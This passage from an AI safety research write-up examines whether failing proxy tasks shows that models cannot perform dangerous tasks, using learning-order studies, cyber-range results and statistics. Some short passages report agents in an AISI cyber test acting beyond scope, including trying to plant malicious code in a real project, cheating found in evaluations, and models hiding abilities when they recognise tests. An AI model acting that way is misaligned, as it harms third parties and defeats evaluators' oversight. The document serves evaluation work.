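When a test is short, a model can pass a fixed threshold by guessing. Several of the logic tasks have 12 true-or-false questions. A model that guesses has about a 2% chance of getting at least ten right at any one checkpoint, but a 32% chance of doing so at least once over 20 checkpoints if the guesses are independent. Requiring three successes in a row removes most of these lucky passes.

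### Whether other training runs agree

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, tried to change how skills develop. They trained four copies of a 254-million-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of web text. Three had first trained on symbolic data: formal logical derivations, simple algorithms or artificial bracket languages. The copy that started with logic needed 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the copy with no symbolic training to reach 80% average accuracy on 17 of the tasks from Liu and colleagues.

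The order in which skills appeared changed less than the speed at which they appeared. Rank correlations between the four copies were between 0.56 and 0.90. But each comparison covers only 10 to 15 tasks, and with 15 tasks, a measured correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from near zero to about 0.84. Each condition also had only one full run.

The same study appears to reproduce the first-letter inversion. Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one symbolically trained copy reached 80%. These included giving a word's first letter as a capital but not simply giving its first letter, so at least one copy must have passed the composite task while falling short on its supposed component. Another task they kept, giving the first letter of a word's plural, hardly ever requires forming the plural. For example, "child" and "children" both start with "c".

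Agreement across models is much broader in word prediction. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined 1,418 checkpoints from transformers, the usual design for language models, and from two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. Early in training, the models' predictions mostly tracked how common each word is. Later they tracked which words tend to follow the previous word, and then the previous two, three and four. When models of the three designs trained on the same text in the same order, their predictions correlated at 0.93 or more from the 80th training step onwards.

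These phases do not form a prerequisite hierarchy. As predictions moved closer to the statistics of longer sequences, they moved away from those of shorter ones, so a model can abandon an early phase instead of building on it. The study also does not record which tasks a model can do.

School mathematics is a better test of whether the shared order matches human expectations. In *MathCAMPS*, Mishra, Poesia and colleagues (2024) wrote problems for 44 skills in the US curriculum from kindergarten to eighth grade and tested checkpoints of Pythia-12B on them. Kindergarten and first-grade skills came first, but a sixth-grade skill appeared about midway. All 22 finished models in the published table also did better on the sixth-grade problems than on those for fourth or fifth grade. Models may therefore share an order that differs from the curriculum's, which is another reason for caution about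 the curriculum-based prerequisites that Cui and colleagues used.

### Frequency as a common cause

Models might learn skills in the same order simply because some skills are more useful for predicting text. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network's knowledge consists of discrete units, or *quanta*, each either learned or not. Training favours the quanta that reduce prediction error most, so a network that has learned n quanta should have learned exactly the first n in that order, which would make the quanta a perfect Guttman scale.

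They also assume that the use of quanta follows a power law. The k-th quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), and the training time needed to learn it is inversely proportional to that share:

time to learn the k-th quantum ∝ k^(α+1)

With α = 0.4, the tenth quantum takes about 25 times as long as the first.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 artificial subtasks, each of which required a network to decide whether a particular set of three binary digits contained an odd or even number of 1s. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of how often they appeared. No subtask was part of any other, so this order arose without prerequisites.

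Real language models fit the theory less closely. For most words, prediction improves at several model sizes instead of in one jump, which suggests that several quanta contribute. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory usually underestimates how quickly error falls with more training steps.

If the frequency of skills in the training data sets the order in which they are learned, changing the data should change that order. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) showed this in small transformers that had to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples they had just seen. When one task made up 90% of the early data and its share then fell gradually to half, all 100 networks learned both tasks, one after the other. Starting with mostly the other task worked equally well. With an even mixture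 throughout, only 22 of 100 networks learned both tasks, and they learned them together.

Skills can also appear in order because one depends on another. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) modified the odd-or-even problem so that one composite task covered all the digits of four simpler ones. When the training data included the simpler tasks, networks learned those first, and 27 of 40 went on to learn the composite. When the data contained only the composite, none of 40 learned it within two billion examples. Removing the simpler tasks in this way gives far better evidence of a prerequisite than order alone. However, it shows only that the networks needed those tasks to learn the composite within that budget, not to perform it, and the researchers call the task "fairly contrived".

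Removing component skills can have a less drastic effect. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023) found sets of skills in which training on a mixture teaches one skill faster than training on that skill alone. The other skills speed up learning, but a developer with enough data could teach that skill without them.

### What changes after reinforcement learning

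Nearly all the evidence on learning order comes from models trained only to predict text and tested on tasks as simple as capitalising a word. The models in current safety cases have also been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. No published study appears to have compared the order of a set of skills before and after such training, but several have examined parts of the question.

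He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained some copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and others directly on the harder task of performing sequences of operations. Training on single operations often did little to improve performance on sequences, but training on sequences generally preserved or improved performance on single operations. Two other models showed the same pattern.

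This is encouraging for hierarchies, since reinforcement learning generally did not produce models that lacked the component skills. But a model cannot complete a sequence of insertions without inserting, whereas a real attack may be possible by several routes. The number of steps alone also does not determine the order in which models learn tasks. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tested models on a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, and found that they mastered expressions whose operations divide into evenly sized parts before those whose operations form a long chain.

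Reinforcement learning can also reorder test results without adding any new ability. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the versions they started from, on mathematics and physics. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit and getting answers right more often. Problems that the earlier version had got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting losses of the same kind. If such training raised a model's success rate on a harder task from 30% to 85% and left an easier one at 70%, the model would pass only the harder task at an 80% threshold. This would count as a violation of the hierarchy, even though the model could do both tasks before the training.

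More attempts per problem give a cleaner comparison. *AuXSpec* (2026) gave a model up to 256 attempts at each of 300 problems in writing formal program specifications, before and after reinforcement learning. The later version solved 33 problems that the earlier one did not, and failed only one that the earlier version had solved. Loevinger's H, calculated with models in place of tasks, is about 0.89, compared with 0.38 for the single-attempt comparison of Claude and GPT-4.1 mini. This near-perfect nesting shows that the training preserved what the model could already do. Some of the 33 problems may not reflect new abilities, because the gap between the two versions was still narrowing as attempts increased.

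Models do lose abilities in other training runs. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can shrink the set of problems a model can solve, because it mostly reinforces those the model already solves and interferes with the rest. The losses should then fall mainly on problems the model rarely solved. These are usually the harder ones, so losing them would leave a hierarchy intact. Training is more likely to violate the hierarchy if it neglects an easy skill that the training problems seldom reward on its own.

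Specialised fine-tuning is a more direct way to reorder skills, since it changes how often each one appears in the data. If frequency produced the shared order, an attacker could train an open-weight model on thousands of examples of one attack step and have it learn that step before the skills that normally come first. If the step truly depends on those skills, that would limit the effect, as it did for the networks trained only on the composite odd-or-even task. But a pretrained model already has many of the component skills, including some it may have even though it failed a proxy task for them.

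## What results exist on complete threat tasks

Nearly all the evidence on prerequisites in language models comes from harmless tasks such as school maths, logic puzzles and changing the case of a word. Results on anything close to a complete threat task are rare. Most come from computer security, where models can attack simulated networks. Even there, a comparison may cover only two or three models.

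### The window for a test

Testers have a limited time to check the claim that every model that passes a threat task also passes its proxy. Until a model passes the threat task, no result can contradict the claim. Once every model strong enough to pass the threat task also passes the proxy, a contradiction is unlikely.

The number of violations that unrelated tasks would produce, which is the baseline for Loevinger's H, shows the window opening and closing. For 20 models, it might develop like this:

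| Period | Models that pass the proxy | Models that pass the threat task | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the window | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| During the window | 14 | 4 | 4 × 6/20 = 1.2 |
| After the window | 20 | 10 | 0 |

Before and after the window, H is undefined because it equals 1 − 0/0. Testers could make it defined by adding to the last row 20 old models that fail both tasks. The expected number of violations would rise to 10 × 20/40 = 5, and with none observed, H would be a perfect 1. But the old models fail almost everything, so this score would show only that they are less capable overall than the other models.

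One set of proxy tasks went from too hard to too easy for models in about a year. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a suite of "narrow" cyber tasks, self-contained exercises in skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions by taking it apart). No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

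The next month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* described a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview that solved all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt. AISI estimates that each would take a human expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and did so on the sixth as well once AISI removed a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate how long a task they can handle. Because the strongest models rarely fail tasks in this suite, they have few chances to violate a hierarchy that uses it as the proxy.

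### The UK institute's first two cyber ranges

AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, come closer to a complete attack. One, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment.

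Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. The newer checkpoint completed it in six of ten and also became the first to complete Cooling Tower, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. AISI had tested seven other models on both ranges earlier in the year, and none had completed either. If a pass means at least one complete solution, the ten systems (counting the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview separately) fill a two-by-two table:

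| | Completes The Last Ones | Does not complete it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes Cooling Tower | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| Does not complete it | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 3 | 7 | 10 |

There are no violations, so H is 1, but this is very weak evidence that The Last Ones is a prerequisite of Cooling Tower. Only one system completed Cooling Tower, so only that system could have produced a violation. If the two ranges were unrelated, the expected number of violations would be 0.7, and there would be a 30% chance of seeing none. General ability could also explain the pattern, because the system that completed both ranges was the strongest of the ten.

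The failures are also hard to interpret. The earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of Cooling Tower, so its failure doesn't show whether it could have attacked the operational technology.

Both ranges are also easier than a real attack, because the model starts with access to the network and nobody is defending it. Completing The Last Ones is still a proxy for attacking a well-defended company, although a much closer one than completing a single exercise.

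### Narrow tasks beside a full range

Comparing results on AISI's narrow tasks and its ranges would be the most natural test of an inability argument, because the narrow tasks are meant to measure skills used in a full attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports both for two open-weight models, using 70 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks at every level. But on The Last Ones, a 32-step range, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5, averaging 11 steps compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

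GLM-5.2's result is not a violation, because it did worse on the range than its narrow score would suggest. It does show that two models with the same proxy score can differ considerably on the larger task. AISI notes that a model may stall because it lacks a particular cyber skill or because it can't sustain a long plan, and that the number of steps completed doesn't show which.

AISI's charts give each model's average score at each level of difficulty, so readers can compare models but can't tell whether a model that completed the range had failed a particular narrow task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models score higher overall than their predecessors but do worse on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

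Results on the steps within a range can't replace results on separate tasks, because AISI arranges the steps in a chain and a model normally reaches step 20 by completing the steps before it. A table of the steps each model completed would therefore look like a perfect Guttman scale even if the underlying skills had no natural order.

### A candidate violation

The best candidate for a violation is Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it in July, and it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They also ran it on ExploitBench, in which models try to turn 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits. The highest level of success is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker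 run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41.

Suppose a developer had used arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench as the proxy and completing The Last Ones as the threat task. Kimi K3 fails the proxy, so the developer would have declared it safe, even though it passes the threat task. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it access.

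The simplest explanation is that ExploitBench was never a prerequisite for The Last Ones. The Last Ones was designed with a path for the attacker, and a model may be able to follow it without writing a new browser exploit. The violation would then be real, but it would refute only a hierarchy that a careful red team might not have proposed.

The violation also depends on what counts as a pass. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench overall because the benchmark gives credit for lesser achievements, such as making the program crash. If the proxy were one of those achievements, Kimi K3 might pass it, which would remove the violation. The violation would also disappear if a model had to complete the range in at least half of its attempts to pass, because Kimi K3 would then fail the threat task.

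Chance could also be responsible. A model with a 5% chance of full success on each vulnerability would still fail all 41 about 12% of the time. The single success on the range could be luck too. Two days before the Kimi K3 assessment, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. That doesn't mean Kimi K3 cheated in this run, but testers would need to read the log before treating one success as proof of ability.

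Results for Kimi K3 on the narrow suite would allow a more useful comparison, but the assessment has none. Kimi K3 is among the weaker models known to have completed The Last Ones, so it is one of those most likely to fail some narrow tasks. Its hosting arrangements limited what AISI and CAISI could run, and AISI planned to run the narrow suite after Moonshot released the weights.

### The hardest range came too late for the easy tests

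In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route for the attacker. AISI tested three OpenAI models on it with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive as having expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

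Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, ran two of the same models on other tasks. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, covers 22 short "atomic" challenges in three areas, ten longer scenarios called CyScenarioBench, and FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware. The table lists the report's average success rates beside the Zero Energy results.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
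|---|---|---|
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Zero Energy | no runs solved | all 11 finished runs solved |

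If the short network attacks are the proxy and the pass mark is 80%, both models pass the proxy, but only GPT-6 Astra solves Zero Energy. Because neither model fails the proxy, the expected number of violations is 1 × 0/2 = 0. Comparing these two models could no longer test whether the proxy is a prerequisite for Zero Energy, even before AISI ran them on the range.

The same results show why a developer should not rely on a single proxy. Success on the evasion challenges barely changed between the two models, while success on the long scenarios more than doubled, so a developer who tracked only evasion would have missed the increase. An attacker may still need evasion, since both models passed about half of those challenges and may already have had enough of the skill for the scenarios.

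FrontierCyber is closer to a real threat task than any simulated network. In each challenge, Irregular gives the model a current product with no planted flaw and a goal, such as altering protected data. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra also found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software and mobile devices, which Irregular is disclosing to the parties responsible.

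FrontierCyber's levels are based on predicted difficulty, and the predictions were partly wrong. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better at each step from easy to hard, though differences of one or two percentage points could easily be chance. A developer who saw a model fail most of the medium challenges would have had little reason to assume it must do even worse on the hard ones. These scores are averages over different challenges, so they are evidence against the predicted difficulty order but don't show that any particular prerequisite is false.

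CyScenarioBench's scenarios would suit a test of prerequisites because they use attack trees, diagrams that show which conditions an attacker must meet before each step. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. To test whether the individual skills are necessary, researchers would have to look for the opposite case, in which a model completes the scenario but fails a separate test of a step in the tree.

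*AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) provides several ranges that anyone can use, which could make such comparisons possible outside governments and security companies. It found that leading systems completed a substantial share of realistic attack tasks but often gave different results on repeated runs. A results table built from it would therefore need several runs for each model.

### Cybench and self-replication

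Cybench, the set of capture-the-flag tasks by Zhang and colleagues, reports each model's success rates and allows comparison between component steps and the complete task. But its step-by-step questions partly give away earlier answers. US AISI (2024), the American institute that preceded CAISI, used Cybench to assess OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Such results can show whether a model that captures a flag can also do the component steps, but they don't connect either ability to a real attack, because the complete task is still a capture-the-flag exercise.

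Self-replication means an AI system copying itself to other computers without permission. RepliBench, which AISI released in 2025, tests component abilities rather than the complete task of self-replicating in the real world. A benchmark like this gives results for possible prerequisites but not for the complete task, so it can't show a model completing the task while failing a prerequisite.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* separates "precursors", skills that come before a hazardous capability, from simplified self-replication. A model that managed the simplified version while failing a precursor would be a violation of the hierarchy worth investigating. But the published chart shows only the best result so far in each category, and the two best results may come from different models. If one model scored 90% on precursors and 10% on self-replication, and another scored 20% and 60%, the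 chart would show 90% and 60%. Readers would not see that the second model did better on self-replication than on precursors.

### Biology trials measure people

The evidence on biological weapons is harder to put in a results table because the threat task involves physical laboratory work, which language models can't do by themselves. Developers can test a model's knowledge of biology with written questions, and by 2024 leading models matched PhD students on some demanding tests. The nearest safe experiment to the threat task is a randomised trial in a wet lab, a laboratory for handling liquids and living material. Researchers assign novices to work with a model or to use only the internet, then compare how many in each group complete a harmless procedure.

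The usual result of such a trial is *uplift*, the improvement that the model makes to people's performance. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes measuring it by a ratio:

uplift = success rate of people with the model/success rate of people without it

If 4 of 80 people succeed without the model and 8 of 80 succeed with it, the uplift is a factor of 2. This is evidence about the harm the model could enable, but it isn't a pass or fail by the model. The model may give correct instructions to someone who then contaminates a sample, or a skilled participant may notice and correct the model's errors. A model with poor biology knowledge could also produce uplift by helping people plan their work or interpret what went wrong.

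*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends a third condition, in which the AI system attempts the same task alone. This would supply the missing result for a written plan, but not for laboratory work, which a language model can't physically do. Researchers could instead treat each combination of a model and a group of people as one row, but they would need a new group for every model. With 80 people per group, a table of 20 models would need 1,600 participants, plus 80 who work without a model.

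Existing uplift studies are far from providing such a table. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* criticises those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for small samples, missing control groups and methods too different to compare. It recommends planning trials around the smallest effect that matters for safety and suggests a fivefold uplift as an example. A trial just large enough to detect a fivefold effect could easily miss a doubling, so a finding of no significant uplift would be weak evidence that a model can't help.

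Saturated knowledge tests also leave few chances to see a violation. If every model that researchers think is worth the expense of a laboratory trial passes the written test, the trials cannot show that people could succeed with help from a model that fails it.

### Accidental evidence from real systems

In 2026, AI agents at several organisations went beyond what their testers intended. One incident happened at AISI in late July, when it gave agents internet access during a cyber test. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports 19 actions outside the test's scope, in 10 of 122 runs by seven models. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project, but the project's human maintainer rejected it. AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026)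 quotes, describes the attempts as unsuccessful.

The incident shows that some models can begin a real attack and carry out several steps of it, but not that they can complete one. It is also a badly biased sample, because AISI had chosen models for a cyber test, switched off some of their safety filters and given them internet access. Incidents also come to light only when someone notices them. A results table needs failures as well as successes, and accidents don't supply failures. Nobody had asked the agents to attack outsiders, so a run without such an action doesn't show whether the model could have done so.

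### Why there are so few results

Many threat tasks are illegal and dangerous even as experiments, which is the most obvious obstacle to testing them. Testers can't attack a working power grid or make a pathogen to find out whether a proxy predicted success. Simulations are also risky when agents have tools that work outside them. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring.

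Safe simulations are expensive to build but can be cheap to run. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, but Constantin reports a median cost of $168 for a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra. Testing older models on an existing range is therefore cheap compared with building another. In biology trials, adding models is the expensive part, because each one requires more people and laboratory time.

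The most useful models may be gone by the time a range is ready. Developers can change or withdraw closed models, while AISI points out that open-weight models remain available to anyone who has a copy. Testing only models still on sale would leave out many from the brief period when some models could do the harder task and others still failed the proxy. A model can also change while keeping its name, as happened with the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview.

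Older results can't always fill the gap, because testers change the tools and token budgets they give models. AISI reports that no model it tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. About 8% of the narrow tasks also needed at least 10 million. But the scores AISI uses to compare models over time come from attempts limited to 2.5 million tokens, while its ranges allow up to 100 million.

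That fortyfold difference in elicitation can create false violations. GPT-5.5's weaker result on one of the six longest tasks would be an example if a tester had chosen that task as the proxy. Giving the proxy and the threat task the same budget would not entirely solve the problem, because a fixed budget cuts off long tasks first and so makes the threat task look harder than it is. Testers would need to raise the budget on both until success rates stop improving.

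Some existing results are kept secret. Irregular withholds technical details of the new vulnerabilities that GPT-6 Astra found, because attackers could use them against systems that are still exposed. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing advanced models. There are good reasons to keep such tests secret, including the risk that future models will learn the answers. But a developer could give each task a neutral label and publish whether each model passed or failed it, which would provide the data needed to check a hierarchy without revealing how any attack works.

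## How to test a hierarchy when few models can do the hardest task

Only a model that passes the harder task can violate a hierarchy, so few results on the hardest tasks could test one, even if testers published them all. Suppose five models complete a simulated network attack, and all five can also do its supposed prerequisite. That result is still compatible with 45% of all models capable of the attack lacking the prerequisite.

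### What a clean record can rule out

The *violation rate*, v, is the share of models able to do the harder task that cannot do the easier one. If the tested models are independent draws from one population, the chance that n of them show no violation is (1 − v)^n. The 95% upper bound on v is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Models that pass the harder task, with no violations | Upper bound on the violation rate |
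|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even if all twenty capable models tested have the prerequisite, about one capable model in seven could therefore still lack it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to harmful prompts and also finds that ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 trials with no harmful result. That many prompts is easy to find, since one public benchmark has 520. But there may never be 299 separately developed models that can carry out a serious cyberattack.

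The bound also doesn't directly give a developer the chance that a model that fails the proxy can still do the threat task. That chance depends on how many models fail the proxy. Suppose 20% of models can do the threat task and 14% of those fail the proxy, which is the upper bound on the violation rate. Violations then make up 2.8% of all models. If 40% of all models fail the proxy, 7% of those can do the threat task, but if only 5% fail it, the figure rises to 56%.

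### Related models count for less

Six versions of one model are not six independent tests. Survey statisticians correct for this with a *design effect*, which measures how much information is lost when respondents come in similar groups. For n models in families of m, with a correlation of ρ between members of the same family:

effective number = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 30 models in five families of six, with a correlation of 0.6 between models in the same family, the effective number of models is 30/(1 + 5 × 0.6) = 7.5. The upper bound rises from 10% to about 33%.

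This calculation assumes that families are the same size, that any two members of a family are equally similar, and that families are independent of each other. It is only approximate when the number of violations is near zero. If the violation rate varies between families according to a beta distribution with the same correlation, the bound is 26%. If all members of a family behave alike, there are effectively only five observations and the bound is 45%.

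If no model has violated the hierarchy, testers can't estimate how strongly violations correlate between models, so they have to use a correlation measured on other kinds of error. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images. Their results correlated at 0.67 within model families and 0.53 across them, and by one measure the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models judging the same software packages provided about as much information as 1.6 independent judges.

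These figures may be too pessimistic for a hierarchy test. Models often fail the same questions because those questions are hard, which raises the correlation even between unrelated models. A hierarchy test uses the same two tasks for every model, so only the extra similarity between models in the same family matters. If the correlations in *Hidden Clones* reflect only question difficulty and family, the remaining family correlation is (0.67 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or about 0.30. The 30 models would then be equivalent to 12 independent ones, and the bound would be 22%.

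But models from the same family may not be the most alike. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates and found that their errors were strongly correlated, but that models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

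*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same architecture make more similar errors, and so do more accurate models. This is a problem for a hierarchy test because the models that pass the hardest task are usually the most accurate.

Treating each family as a single observation is therefore a sensible default, but it may not be the worst case. If every family learned from much the same internet text, even many families would provide little evidence about a model trained on something else.

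### Tests that allow for slips and lucky passes

The bounds above also assume that each result shows what a model can do. Repeated attempts are the simplest way to make this more likely. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) studied agents that sometimes do irreversible damage during a task. The most capable model did such damage on only one task, and a single run of that task would miss it 84% of the time. If runs are independent, it takes 18 to bring the chance of missing the damage below 5%. But runs are not independent if a model recognises the test and decides to hide an ability. Kaur points out that when one such decision governs all the results, they can provide only limited information, however many there are.

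Educational psychologists faced similar problems in the 1970s, when they tested whether students learn skills in a fixed sequence. White and Clark (1973), in *A test of inclusion which allows for errors of measurement*, developed a test of whether everyone with one skill also has another. It requires two or three questions per skill. The test counts the respondents who get every question on the harder skill right and every question on the easier skill wrong, and compares that count with what errors alone would produce.

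Suppose that 40 of 100 models can do both tasks, 30 can do only the easier one and 30 can do neither, so the hierarchy is true. Models slip on 10% of attempts at the easier task and get a lucky pass on 5% of attempts at the harder one, and there are no other errors. With one question per task, the expected number of false violations is:

40 × 0.1 + 30 × 0.1 × 0.05 + 30 × 0.05 = 5.65

With two questions per task, each error has to happen twice:

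40 × 0.1² + 30 × 0.1² × 0.05² + 30 × 0.05² ≈ 0.48

If errors on the two questions are independent, three or more apparent violations would now occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so they would be good evidence against the hierarchy.

White and Clark's test can be too lenient. Whelan (1982), in *A Study Investigating a Hierarchical Model Relating to Stoichiometric Calculations*, explains that it estimates error rates from respondents who get one question right and one wrong. It assumes that these respondents have the skill if it is the easier one and lack it if it is the harder one. These assumptions make the expected number of false violations as large as possible, so the test rarely rejects a true hierarchy. A safety tester should worry more about accepting a false one. In the example above, if two of the 40 most capable models truly lacked the easier skill, there would still be fewer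 than three apparent violations about 63% of the time.

The test also starts by assuming that the hierarchy is true, and a small table rarely provides enough evidence to reject it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends following a non-significant result with an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect lies within limits fixed in advance. For a hierarchy, this means showing that the violation rate is below a stated maximum. Owston (1979), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach to the “Test of Inclusion”*, came closer to this by estimating the share of people who have only the harder skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. But standard margins of error are unreliable when the true share is near zero, as it would be if the hierarchy held.

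*Ordering theory*, which William Bart and David Krus proposed in 1973, is simpler. Testers choose a tolerance, such as 5%, and accept a prerequisite if the share of exceptions does not exceed it. The method needs only one result per task, but it doesn't estimate errors or measure confidence in the conclusion. Setting the tolerance as a share of all models is also risky when few of them can do the harder task. If five of 100 models pass the harder task and all five fail the easier one, the exceptions are 5% of the models, so testers would accept the prerequisite even though every model that passed the harder task violates it.

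Dayton and Macready (1976), in *A probabilistic model for validation of behavioral hierarchies*, offered a way to test a whole hierarchy at once, including one with branches. Researchers can also use it to compare how well two rival hierarchies fit the same data. It works much like the basic local independence model and also needs a large sample. However, the version Whelan used has one guessing rate and one forgetting rate for all tasks, which leaves fewer numbers to estimate but means a single badly worded task can distort the estimates for the others.

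Whelan's study shows why a hierarchy derived from data should be tested again on new data. He applied all three methods to a proposed hierarchy of nine chemistry skills, using results from 237 students. The proposed hierarchy failed, but an alternative with eight of the skills fitted the data. The alternative's order for three of the lower skills seemed illogical, so Whelan collected more data on them and found that the order first proposed was right.

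A method can also validate almost any order. Phillips and Kane, in *On Validating Learning Hierarchies*, gave 111 children two addition tests, one with the questions in the proposed order of skills and one with the same questions in random order. Both orders passed on an index meant to measure how much each skill helped with the next. Testers should therefore run the same analysis on a scrambled order or on unrelated tasks with similar pass rates. If the result still looks like a hierarchy, the method isn't detecting prerequisites.

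### When the results are scores

Many safety tests produce scores, such as the number of steps completed in an attack. Turning these into passes and failures discards information. *Necessary condition analysis*, developed by the management researcher Jan Dul, works with the scores directly.

Researchers plot each model's proxy score on the horizontal axis and its score on the harder task on the vertical axis. If a high proxy score is necessary for a high score on the harder task, the upper left corner of the plot should be empty. They draw a ceiling along the edge of the empty area, then divide that area by the total area in which scores could fall to get an effect size from 0 to 1. The ceiling also shows the lowest proxy score at which any model has reached a given score on the harder task, which could help a developer choose a threshold.

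With few models, the corner can be empty by chance. Suppose three models score 20, 50 and 80 on the proxy and 10, 40 and 90 on the harder task. With a stepped ceiling, and measuring only within the range of observed scores, the effect size is:

(30 × 80 + 30 × 50)/(60 × 80) ≈ 0.81

By Dul's rules of thumb, an effect size above 0.5 is very large. But with only three models, randomly shuffling the harder-task scores would produce this order one time in six. Adding a single specialist model that scored 20 on the proxy and 90 on the harder task would reduce the effect size to zero.

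This sensitivity is useful if the specialist's scores are correct, since one real exception shows that the easier skill isn't necessary for the harder task. It is a problem if the specialist used a shortcut on the harder task or failed the proxy despite having the skill it tests. The analysis also can't distinguish a prerequisite from general ability, since either could explain why no models pass the harder task but fail the easier one.

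### Showing that an ability is absent

To find a violation, testers must show that a model cannot do the easier task, and to make an inability argument, they must show that it cannot do the proxy. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats this as a one-sided test, in which testers choose a success rate that would be worrying and calculate whether the results are strong enough to conclude that the true rate is lower. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this standard to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too few trials to support the policy claims made alongside them.

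They also propose *sequential testing*, in which testers update the evidence after each attempt and stop once it is strong enough. This can require up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. Suppose testers want to know whether a model's success rate is 10% or 1%. Each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio in favor of 1% by 0.99/0.9 = 1.1, and each success divides it by 10. If testers accept a 5% chance of each kind of mistake, they can stop when the ratio reaches 19, which takes 31 failures in a row. A test with a fixed number of attempts would need 61.

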